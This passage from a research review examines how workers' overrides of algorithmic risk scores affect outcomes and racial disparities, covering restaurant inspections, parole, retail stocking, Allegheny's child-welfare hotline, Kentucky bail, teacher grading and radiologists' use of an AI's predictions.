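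Before each two-week period, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city mixed their top choices with those of the algorithms in random order and asked the inspectors to work down the list. They mostly went to the restaurants they had chosen themselves. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft of the study, reports that they visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 29 percent of those that only the simple algorithm had ranked there and 27 percent of those that only the Yelp model had. Yet they found about 12 points of violations at the algorithms' choices, compared with about 7 at the restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly.

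The true gap may be smaller, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had also visited restaurants lower on the algorithms' lists, not just those near the top. But an inspector with outside information might pick out the dirty restaurants regardless of their rank. In that case, skipping the others was good judgment, and that judgment partly explains the high violation count.

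This could explain the whole gap only if the inspectors had remarkable judgment. The skipped restaurants would have to average about 5 points or less, under half the average at the visited ones, for the algorithms' full lists to be no better than the inspectors' own choices. Inspectors who could sort restaurants that well should have written better lists themselves.

Managers elsewhere still valued inspectors' knowledge. The researchers interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which let inspectors decide what to prioritize. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier when the season starts and are then more likely to fall behind on hygiene. An average of past violations would not reflect this, although a city could easily add the baseball schedule to a model.

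### Setting the level of parole supervision

Parole officers in Georgia often override a risk score, but the evidence does not show that these overrides do harm. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released from the state's prisons between 2013 and 2015. The score runs from 1 to 10, and the recommendation is standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Among the 8,352 people in the analysis, all with scores next to one of the two cutoffs, officers chose a stricter level than recommended for 1,254 and a lighter one for 941, an override rate of about 26 percent.

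Within three years, police had rearrested 62 percent of the people whose officers followed the recommendation, 55 percent of those supervised more strictly than recommended, and 63 percent of those supervised less strictly. After various adjustments for people's records and circumstances, stricter overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, and lighter overrides with no clear difference. If these estimates reflect the effects of the officers' choices, stricter overrides prevented arrests, and lighter ones saved staff time with little or no increase in arrests.

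There is reason to doubt the estimated benefit of stricter supervision. Assamidanov and Powell use the random assignment of officers to parolees, which makes officers' caseloads comparable. But each officer chooses whom to supervise more strictly than the score recommended, and the study compares those people with others whose officers followed the score. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick out riskier people, so the true benefit must be larger than the estimate. The records only partly support this. People under stricter supervision had more past arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs, all of which usually go with a lower chance of rearrest.

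As in the bail study, even a real reduction might come mostly from the supervision itself rather than the officers' judgment. To credit their judgment, researchers would have to show that closer supervision helped the people officers chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, another study of officers who set supervision levels, is subtitled "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction". Both findings could be true, because officers may prevent some arrests by supervising more people closely even if they are no better than the score at predicting who will be arrested.

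### Keeping products in stock

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a field experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. A tool flagged products that particular stores should stop selling, and the merchants in charge of those products could keep them. For each of about 4,400 flagged products, the chain followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15 percent of the stores and the merchant in the rest. The experiment could therefore compare results for the same product under both decisions, which is impossible for a single defendant or restaurant.

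The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. Merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing. The experiment did not establish why. One plausible reason is that past sales are a poor guide to future sales of a growing product. A merchant may know that a popular car model is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out, before this has affected sales.

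A second experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a car parts chain where an algorithm set stock levels from a sales forecast. Profit was 4.92 percent higher on average when merchants could adjust the forecast than when they could not. Growing products are very unlikely to account for the whole gain, because the study's *Web Appendix* lists only 521 of them among 17,476 products.

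The two experiments let merchants override the tool in different ways. In the first, they could override its final decision, but only by keeping a product it had recommended dropping. Merchants who were too fond of their own products would therefore always have erred by keeping too many. In the second, they changed one input, and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. This difference may be why they did better in the second experiment, but the experiments also covered different decisions and sets of products.

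### Goals that the outcome measure leaves out

A worker whose overrides lower the measured outcome may be pursuing something that the researchers did not measure. This objection could be raised against almost any study, so it needs its own evidence. If workers are trading some of one benefit for more of another, the gain should appear in some other measure.

Recruiters might have accepted that a worker would leave early if the worker was fast. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who completed slightly fewer tasks per hour, though the difference could be due to chance. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate probably raised output by less than 1 percent of the average, if it raised output at all. Recruiters were also unlikely to be looking for good teammates, because the employees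 worked alone. This evidence counts against speed and teamwork as reasons for the exceptions, but output per hour does not measure accuracy or politeness to callers. Error rates or customer ratings for the same employees would show whether recruiters were selecting for those qualities.

The reason Boston's inspectors gave most often for skipping restaurants was that the list was made without regard to travel distance. Yet a restaurant chosen by one of the algorithms was often closer than the one they visited next. The restaurants they ranked highly had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found little sign that inspectors gave priority to serious violations or popular restaurants. In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues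 (2023) conclude that inspectors departed from the list partly to serve other objectives, but did not substantially improve on those objectives overall.

Fairness may still justify the inspectors' overrides. The algorithms were more likely than inspectors to choose restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments are wary of targeting. A long record of violations may also mean only that a restaurant once had a strict inspector. In the 2019 version of their paper, Glaeser and colleagues say that their findings do not imply poor decisions, since inspectors may have had aims such as fairness. A researcher could test this by checking whether, among restaurants with the same predicted violations, inspectors were more likely to skip those serving ethnic cuisine. Inspections are also meant to deter violations, including at restaurants not visited that month. Measuring deterrence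 would require tracking hygiene across whole wards for much longer than eight weeks.

The reply is most convincing for parole. Assamidanov and Powell count any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanor, so an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for a shooting. Officers were more likely to impose stricter supervision on people with violent records and on those barred from contacting a victim. They may have been trying to prevent rare, serious crimes, and an officer who did this well could look mediocre at predicting arrests in general. Counting violent arrests separately would help settle the question, but it would require many cases because such arrests are less common.

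It is weakest for the merchants, because the retailer wants profit from them. A merchant might keep an unprofitable part because customers who come in for it also buy other things. But Kesavan and Kushwaha found a similar result when they repeated their analysis in a way that avoided products likely to affect each other's sales. Merchants might also be protecting the chain's reputation for having parts in stock, but testing this would require tracking customers over several years.

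In the later retail experiment, Kesavan and colleagues had data on both forecast accuracy and profit, and found that better forecasts did not necessarily bring higher profits. A study that judged the merchants' adjustments only by forecast accuracy could have reached the wrong conclusion.

### Feedback, incentives and rare facts

Poor feedback may be one reason these workers kept making bad overrides, though none of the studies tested this by varying how much feedback workers got. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may never have learned that a favorite candidate left after a month. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms tell recruiters more about how their hires turn out. The benefit of the hiring test seemed to grow over time, which the researchers take as a sign that staff were learning to use it.

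Boston's inspectors saw the result of every visit, but they chose which restaurants to visit. An inspector who expects seafood restaurants to be dirty and visits many of them will find violations there and feel confirmed, without learning about conditions at the restaurants that were skipped.

Bad incentives are a less likely explanation in Boston. If inspectors left a dirty restaurant for later and a customer complained, they had to make an extra visit, so they had a reason to find the worst places first. They changed wards every two years, which gave them little time to befriend owners. The city told them it had used data to add restaurants to their lists but didn't mention an algorithm, and they reportedly liked the idea. For the recruiters, the researchers had no systematic data on incentives, only a comment from a manager at the testing company that recruiters often have targets to meet.

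The second retail experiment came closest to testing such explanations. Kesavan and colleagues compared products by profit margin, life-cycle stage and supplier size, and reported that merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability help explain when their adjustments raised profit. But the comparisons were between products, so they provide only indirect evidence about the merchants.

Overrides may also have made outcomes worse because workers overrode the tools far more often than they had facts as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. Inspectors passed over about 70 percent of the restaurants that only an algorithm had ranked highly, and they probably didn't know something decisive about so many. People involved in the Boston trial said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, cheap restaurants and older businesses. The data fit this best for age, since the restaurants that inspectors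 favored had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices. A city could look up most of these facts, and the Yelp model already included price. An inspector who relied on them was weighing recorded facts differently from the model, without adding outside information.

In every interview, recruiters got information the model lacked, but it may have been weak. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Dana, Dawes and Peterson showing that interviewers are often too confident in their ability to read candidates. Recruiters who made more exceptions made worse hires, which fits this explanation and favoritism equally well. To tell the two apart, firms would have to ask recruiters to write down the reason for each exception before anyone knows how the new employee turns out.

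## Did overrides reduce racial and other disparities or bring them back?

About 13.5 percent of people in Allegheny County are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child protection hotline involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. This disparity exists before a screener decides anything. Overrides can change only how often staff investigate reported Black and white children.

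A difference in those rates can be justified or unfair. If the reported children in one group are in more danger, investigating both groups equally often would leave more of that group's children unprotected. If the difference comes from prejudice or lopsided records, some families face investigations they shouldn't have. Research on the Allegheny tool mostly starts from the raw percentage-point gap, which does not separate justified differences from unfair ones.

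### Staff compared with the score alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with those the AFST would have made by itself. County leaders say they never use the tool that way, but critics worry that a county short of money might. The hypothetical rule screens in every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The comparison covers reports from August 2016 to May 2018 and uses corrected scores for the months when the software was faulty.

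In April 2022 the county told the team that its data misidentified some children, and sent a better dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The rule would have screened in 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff who had the score screened in 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

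The rule would have screened in about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff screened in about 47 percent. Changing the cutoff can by itself change the gap, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a cutoff of 15 gives one of the largest gaps. In their original data, the staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at every cutoff they tried from 10 upward. In the corrected data, the county's "mandatory" flag covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That was far fewer children than staff screened in, but the flag's gap of 11.7 points was still larger than the staff's.

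Comparing staff with the score at the same rate gives the same answer. In the longer of their two papers on the scoring fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports involving a Black child with all other reports. They then did the same for reports involving a child from a poor neighborhood (one where at least 20 percent of households were below the poverty level). The table's first row uses the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, and the other two rows come from De-Arteaga and colleagues.

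| Groups compared (percent screened in) | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children / white children | 50.5 / 42.7 | 50.2 / 43.1 | 67.9 / 50.0 |
| Reports with a Black child / other reports | 68 / 59 | 62 / 53 | 66 / 51 |
| Reports from poor neighborhoods / other reports | 66 / 61 | 58 / 57 | 65 / 54 |

The first row counts children and the others count reports, so their levels are not comparable. But in every row the score alone has the largest gap, and the racial gap in staff decisions hardly changed when the tool came into use.

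The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. In the first dataset, the rule was correct 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent. In the corrected one, staff were correct 50.4 percent of the time and the rule 48.4 percent. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

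The share of children screened in probably explains much of this reversal. In the first dataset, staff appeared to screen in about 58 percent of Black and white children, close to the rule's 62 percent. In the corrected data, the staff's share fell to 47 percent, while the rule's fell only to 59 percent. If most children stay at home and nobody soon reports them again, anyone who screens in fewer children will do better on this measure, regardless of skill.

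### Why following the score loosely narrows the gap

Cheng and colleagues point out that staff screened out more Black children than white children against the rule. In the original data, they did this for 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children. But a much larger share of Black children had high scores, so staff had more high scores to overrule. Staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child on the same side of the cutoff. They screened out about 31 percent of the Black children and 35 percent of the white children whom the rule would have screened in. They screened in about 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children whom the rule would have screened out.

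De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same with finer controls. Among reports with the same score and type of allegation, handled by the same call screener, the odds of an investigation were about 50 percent higher if the report involved a Black child. Introducing the tool did not clearly change this.

Staff could investigate Black children more often than other children with the same scores and still produce a smaller overall racial gap than a strict cutoff would, because they followed the scores only loosely. Black children tend to have higher scores, so a strict cutoff would lead to a higher rate of investigation for them. Staff weakened this effect by investigating many children with low scores and closing many reports with high ones. Choosing which reports to investigate at random would remove the racial gap entirely, but it would ignore all information about the families.

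A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that staff had good information about Black families. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff reduced disparities by considering factors other than the score. The data fit that conclusion, but those factors could have been a caller's worrying account, the office's workload or inconsistency. The evidence would be better if the Black children whose high scores staff overrode had come to less harm than other children with the same scores, but neither team made that comparison.

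### What screeners said about race and poverty

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues interviewed thirteen hotline workers, apparently the same ones Kawakami and colleagues interviewed. Seven said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five said they did not look at race at all, including a supervisor who said, "I have no idea what races people are."

Five of the screeners said they considered race to allow for bias in what other people report. One described a caller unused to families from other cultures who is shocked to hear a Black parent swear at a child. The screener thought the swearing was tacky but did not hurt the child. Another said that many reports about Black families are "bogus". These screeners distinguished between treating race as a sign of risk and treating it as a reason to doubt the report. Laws against discrimination apply to child protection, so staff had a reason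 to describe their decisions carefully.

More of them talked about poverty and public records. Nine of the thirteen thought the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One screener said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family that had private insurance and saw private therapists. This was partly mistaken, because the county had reported that receiving benefits went with a lower score for 45 percent of families. A supervisor suggested that families on welfare often also have criminal or public mental health records, which could still raise their scores.

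One case from the visits shows how such a discount can be right. A judge had asked the county to look into a family after a juvenile probation hearing. The family had been reported several times before and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times. The score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report, reasoning that an investigation would do no good because the child was already in custody.

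Cheng and colleagues think that adjustments of this kind explain the smaller gap, because Black families have more contact with public agencies. But if staff regularly discounted such scores, Black children should have been less likely than others with the same score to face an investigation, and in the data from 2015 to 2017 they were more likely to. Some screeners may still have made the adjustment, with its effect outweighed by something else. The interviews also took place at least three years after the decisions, and the researchers showed staff the figures on disparities before asking what they thought of them. One supervisor said that reducing the gap was an unintended outcome.

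### Staff before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the AFST, consider a comparison with the score alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without staff. They instead compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that the county could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. After the tool was introduced, the gap was 3.3 percentage points smaller.

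Some of the original gap reflected differences between the reports. For example, reports with a Black child tended to involve more children and younger ones. Among reports with similar features and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points.

The gap shrank most for scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or about two thirds. Most reports with these scores fall under the county's high-risk default. The gap across all scores fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the reduction for the highest scores lasted.

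This is consistent with the finding that the score alone would have widened the gap. Suppose a county receives reports on 100 Black and 100 white children, and 60 of the Black children and 40 of the white children score high.

- Without the tool, staff investigate 70 percent of the high-scoring Black children and 60 percent of the high-scoring white children. Among low scorers, they investigate 50 and 40 percent. That makes 62 Black and 48 white children, a gap of 14 points.
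- With the tool, staff investigate 75 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers, whatever their race. That makes 61 Black and 54 white children, a gap of 7 points.
- If the county simply investigates every child with a high score, it investigates 60 Black and 40 white children, a gap of 20 points.

The tool helps in this example because staff start to treat children with equal scores alike. Overrides help because they stop the difference in scores from fully affecting decisions. But the same freedom to override originally let staff treat children with equal scores differently. In Allegheny, the gap in treatment among children with equal scores shrank most where the county made overriding hardest.

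Estimates of how the gap changed when the tool arrived are harder to reconcile. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap narrowed by only 0.7 points, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change. These two analyses start in 2015 and end by mid-2018, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues cover 2010 into 2019, a period that includes the second version of the tool. The estimates from De-Arteaga and colleagues are also too imprecise to rule out a narrowing of 3 points.

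It is also uncertain whether the tool caused the change. The county introduced it for all its staff at once, and Cheng and colleagues note that other policies were changing around the same time, including the state's child protection law. The pattern across scores supports Rittenhouse and colleagues, since a general effort to reduce bias would not obviously have its largest effect at the scores where the new default applied. They also studied how often the county removed a child from home within three months, comparing reports that the tool could affect with allegations of abuse, which the county always investigates. The racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points more in the reports that the tool could affect, about half the original gap, though the estimate was only marginally significant.

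To test whether the narrower gap was also fairer, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated how differently staff treated Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They defined that potential as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. This unjustified gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They could estimate only a range because the county does not assign reports to screeners at random.

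They also measured apparent mistakes in both directions, each as a share of all reports. Reports that staff closed and that preceded a removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 22 to 18 percent for white children and from 25 to 20 percent for Black children. So, at least on these measures, the narrower gap did not come from staff missing more Black children in danger or putting more white families through fruitless investigations. But a removal depends on someone reporting the family again and on how investigators and courts respond. If investigators and courts are quicker to remove Black children, some of the closed reports on Black families that count as mistakes were not mistakes. The Colorado trial, in which gaps in harm shrank when teams could see a score,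 avoids this problem by measuring harm with hospital records.

### Uneven overrides in court

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began to recommend that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the method of calculating it did not change, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The share of these defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from about 31 percent.

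White defendants gained more from the recommendations than Black defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice. The gap can widen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. If judges in a mostly white county stop requiring money bail for low-risk defendants but judges in a more mixed county do not, white defendants across the state benefit more. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political protection if a defendant they released committed a crime.

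The racial result deserves less weight than the rest of the study because the main text of the April 2025 version of Albright (2025) no longer reports it and uses race only as a control. That version still reports that recommendations change decisions, now estimating a 30 to 40 percent increase in release without money bail for cases near the cutoff. The omission does not mean the racial result was wrong, and Albright had described it as consistent with Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform.

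According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier draft from 2019 also found that judges overrode low and moderate risk predictions more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This would be a more direct form of unequal treatment than differences between counties. The 2024 draft attributes most of the gap to differences between judges.

According to Albright, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, suggests that judges may be more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan that links uneven use of risk assessments to wider gaps between poor and rich defendants. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the less accurate judges were more likely to say they gave weight to demographics, chiefly race.

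Cheng and colleagues present the Allegheny hotline as a counterexample to the research on courts, but the contrast is smaller than it looks because the studies measure different gaps. The hotline's gap across all children is small compared with the one the score alone would produce. Albright measures the gap between people with the same score, and by that measure Allegheny's staff also treated Black families more severely. But after the advice was introduced, the gap at equal scores stayed the same or narrowed in Allegheny, while in Kentucky it seems to have widened. A supervisor in Allegheny had to approve any departure from the strongest recommendations, whereas many of Kentucky's judges evidently felt free to ignore theirs.

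### Overrides that depend on who made the mistake

Kentucky's judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that isolates a similar effect, because the researchers controlled everything the teachers could see. They showed each teacher a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. In half of the scenarios the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and in the other half the student had one and deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what grade they would give.

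The proposed grade was 3 points away from the fair one. When it was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were still 1.39 points away on average, so they corrected only about half of the error. When the same grade supposedly came from an AI, they were 1.59 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 percent, though the raw averages differ by only about 14 percent. When the proposed grade was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

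Teachers rated the AI lower than the human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility, but those who thought the AI was capable were more likely to let its harsh grade stand. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology were the most likely to defer to it.

The teachers knew nothing about the student beyond what was on the page, which contained everything they needed to work out the right grade. Differences in how often they corrected the AI therefore cannot reflect differences in the information they had. At a hospital or hotline, a researcher who saw one group of workers override a tool less often might wrongly conclude that those workers had less information.

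Goulas and colleagues did not vary the student's race or family income, so their experiment does not measure a disparity between groups, but it suggests how one could arise. If a grading tool more often marks one group of students too harshly, and teachers are slow to correct harsh grades from an AI, more of those mistakes will stand than if a human grader had made them. This could happen even if teachers treated all students alike. Each teacher graded one invented exercise and no student received the grade, so the effect may differ where the stakes are higher.

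### True facts that people collect unevenly

An override based on a true and relevant fact can still add to a disparity if workers learn that fact more often about one group than another. Suppose a hotline receives reports on 100 Black and 100 white families with equal scores, and in 20 families of each group a parent drinks heavily. Callers mention the drinking for 16 of the Black families but only 8 of the white ones. A screener who investigates whenever a caller mentions drinking is acting on accurate information that matters for the children's safety. But the screener investigates twice as many Black families as white ones, and misses 12 white families in which a parent drinks heavily, compared with 4 Black families.

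These overrides would also pass the swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency physicians, because within each group, the families the screener investigates are more likely to have a problem than those the screener leaves alone. The test does not check whether workers had the same chance to learn the fact about every family.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that physicians are more likely to report possible abuse if a child is Black and more likely to overlook it if a child is white. An Allegheny screener told Cheng and colleagues about handling a report on a 15-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings and had not been to the dentist in five years. The dentist's office had spent those years trying to get him to come in, but someone else made the report. "And [the dentist] didn't report him, because he's white," the screener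 said. Nobody can establish the dentist's motive from one case, but the screener was right that a family can have a serious problem and no record of it.

Uneven reporting is unlikely to explain the whole disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite newer research that finds real differences between racial groups in the risk of maltreatment, closely tied to poverty. But they also describe a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that difference, so most of it arose in later decisions.

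Screeners can also hear reassuring facts about some families more often than others. A screener may close a report because the caller mentions that a violent father has moved away or that a grandmother has taken the children in. A relative or a teacher who knows the family is more likely to mention such a fact than a stranger is. If one group more often has callers who know the family well, screeners will find its high scores easier to override.

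Screeners who know about biased reporting may respond by doubting reports about Black families. In the drinking example, that would be the wrong correction because all 16 reports of drinking in Black families are true. Dismissing some of them would leave more Black children at risk without protecting any white children. The error is treating a caller's silence about drinking as equally reassuring for both groups. When callers don't mention drinking, 12 of 92 white families have a heavily drinking parent, compared with 4 of 84 Black families. Asking every caller the same question about drinking would help more than discounting the reports the hotline already has.

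## Why do workers with useful information still combine it badly with a score?

A screener who learns something true and relevant from a caller still has to decide how much it should change the estimate of risk. The right amount depends on what information the estimate already reflects. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the chance that an event will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A 10 percent chance, for example, means odds of 1 to 9.

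### Combining evidence in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance of a bad outcome (Y = 1) for a case with features X and outside information V:

P(Y=1 | X, V) = P(Y=1) × P(X, V | Y=1) / P(X, V)

The formula for Y = 0 has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second cancels it and leaves the odds. The chance of seeing X and V together is the chance of seeing X times the chance of seeing V among cases that have X. This gives:

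odds given X and V = base odds × [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [P(V | Y=1, X) / P(V | Y=0, X)]

Each bracket is a likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among cases that end badly divided by how common it is among cases that don't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a bad outcome, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose a hotline receives reports on 1,000 families, and a court will remove a child from 100 of them within two years, so the base rate is 10 percent. Of these 100 families, 40 have a long history with the agency, compared with 90 of the other 900. A long history is four times as common among families that will lose a child, so it multiplies the odds of removal by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a 31 percent chance. A model that uses only the history should give this figure.

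For some of the families with a history, the caller mentions that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children. Callers mention this for 8 of the 40 families that will lose a child (20 percent) and 72 of the 90 that will not (80 percent), so the news divides the odds of losing a child by four. Of the 80 families with both a history and a grandmother, 8 will lose a child. The right estimate is 10 percent, the same as the base rate, because the history and the news about the grandmother cancel out.

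Suppose a screener reads the family's history in the county's files, hears about the grandmother and correctly arrives at 10 percent. The screener then runs the tool, which gives a high score because of the same history. A screener who treats the score as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and ends up at 31 percent. This counts the history twice. It also cancels the effect of the call, since 31 percent is the model's own estimate, made without that information.

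Another screener may have taken the call without opening the file. If a grandmother is equally reassuring in every family, the call alone gives odds of 1:36, or a little under 3 percent, and the score should raise this to 10 percent. This screener should give the score full weight, while the one who read the file should give it none, so general advice to trust the score more, or less, will be wrong for one of them. Allegheny's screeners look up a family's history before they run the tool, so they risk counting it twice.

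A screener has at best a rough sense of how reassuring such a call is for families in general. Using that general figure is correct only if the call and the history are independent given the outcome, or P(V | Y, X) = P(V | Y). That is, among families that will lose a child, callers mention a grandmother equally often whether or not the family has a history, and the same is true among families that won't. This can easily fail, for example if grandmothers tend to move in because a family has been in trouble before. If 40 families with a history will lose a child, and callers mentioned a grandmother for 20 of them instead of 8, the call would be less reassuring, and the right answer would be 22 percent, or 20 families out of 92.

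### Radiologists with and without an AI's prediction

Researchers can measure how far professionals depart from this arithmetic if the same person judges the same case with and without a prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this by asking 227 radiologists to read past chest X-rays from Stanford's health system and give the probability that each of several conditions was present. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

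Participants always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether participants saw the AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most participants assessed each patient once, with one of the four combinations of information. A group of 33 in Vietnam assessed their 60 patients under every combination, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier assessments. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

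Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50 percent. A participant's error was the distance between the probability they gave and 1 if the condition was counted as present, or 0 if it was counted as absent. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

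The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The 4 percent may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the five experts had read the same histories, and a participant who read them too would tend to agree with the experts more.

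Gains and losses roughly cancel in the average. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

These participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray, because the instructions said so and everyone had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. Mistaken beliefs about the model's inputs, which were common among Allegheny's screeners, therefore cannot be the main explanation here. Telling people which features a model uses may correct only part of the problem.

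### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a version of the odds formula. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and a weight on each term then shows how much the radiologist makes of it:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

A radiologist who combined the two correctly would give full weight to both the AI's prediction (b = 1) and their own opinion (d = 1), and would calculate the AI's likelihood ratio given what they had already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists did neither. In the best-fitting version of the model, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's prediction far too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4.

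Underweighting alone cannot explain why predictions made some readings worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but only a quarter as far as they should, still does better than one who doesn't move. The researchers therefore point to another error, signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

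This can move an estimate too far, as with the screener who counted the history twice, or in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30 percent. Someone who has not seen the X-ray should then think the condition more likely. But a radiologist who has seen it and put the chance at 60 percent may have reason to lower that estimate, because the AI usually gives a higher figure when an image looks that suspicious. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although using it correctly would have lowered them.

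The researchers sorted the readings by comparing the AI's evidence taken at face value with what it should have meant to a radiologist who had already studied the image. The average error across all readings was 0.22.

| AI's evidence at face value | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not overstated | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, overstated | 52% | +0.032 |
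| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The changes go in the directions we would expect if radiologists ignored the overlap. But the fitted model predicts much smaller changes, such as −0.018 in the first row, so it explains only part of what the radiologists did.

With the radiologists' weights, the screener who had correctly arrived at 10 percent from the file and the call would move to 17 percent after seeing the score. That is too high because it counts the history twice, but underweighting the score keeps the estimate below the 31 percent that full weight would produce. The same habits would lead the screener who had heard only the call to about 6 percent, which is too low because the right answer is 10.

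An experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, casts some doubt on the formula itself. In it, 377 people in the United States judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation. They barely changed their judgments when the AI confirmed a confident guess, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The formula fitted to the radiologists predicts smaller changes when people are nearly certain and larger ones when they are less sure. Two other updating rules matched the data better. The participants were ordinary people who received a recommendation instead of a probability, so the result is a reason to doubt the exact weights for radiologists. It doesn't affect the finding that predictions made some readings worse, because Agarwal and colleagues observed that directly.

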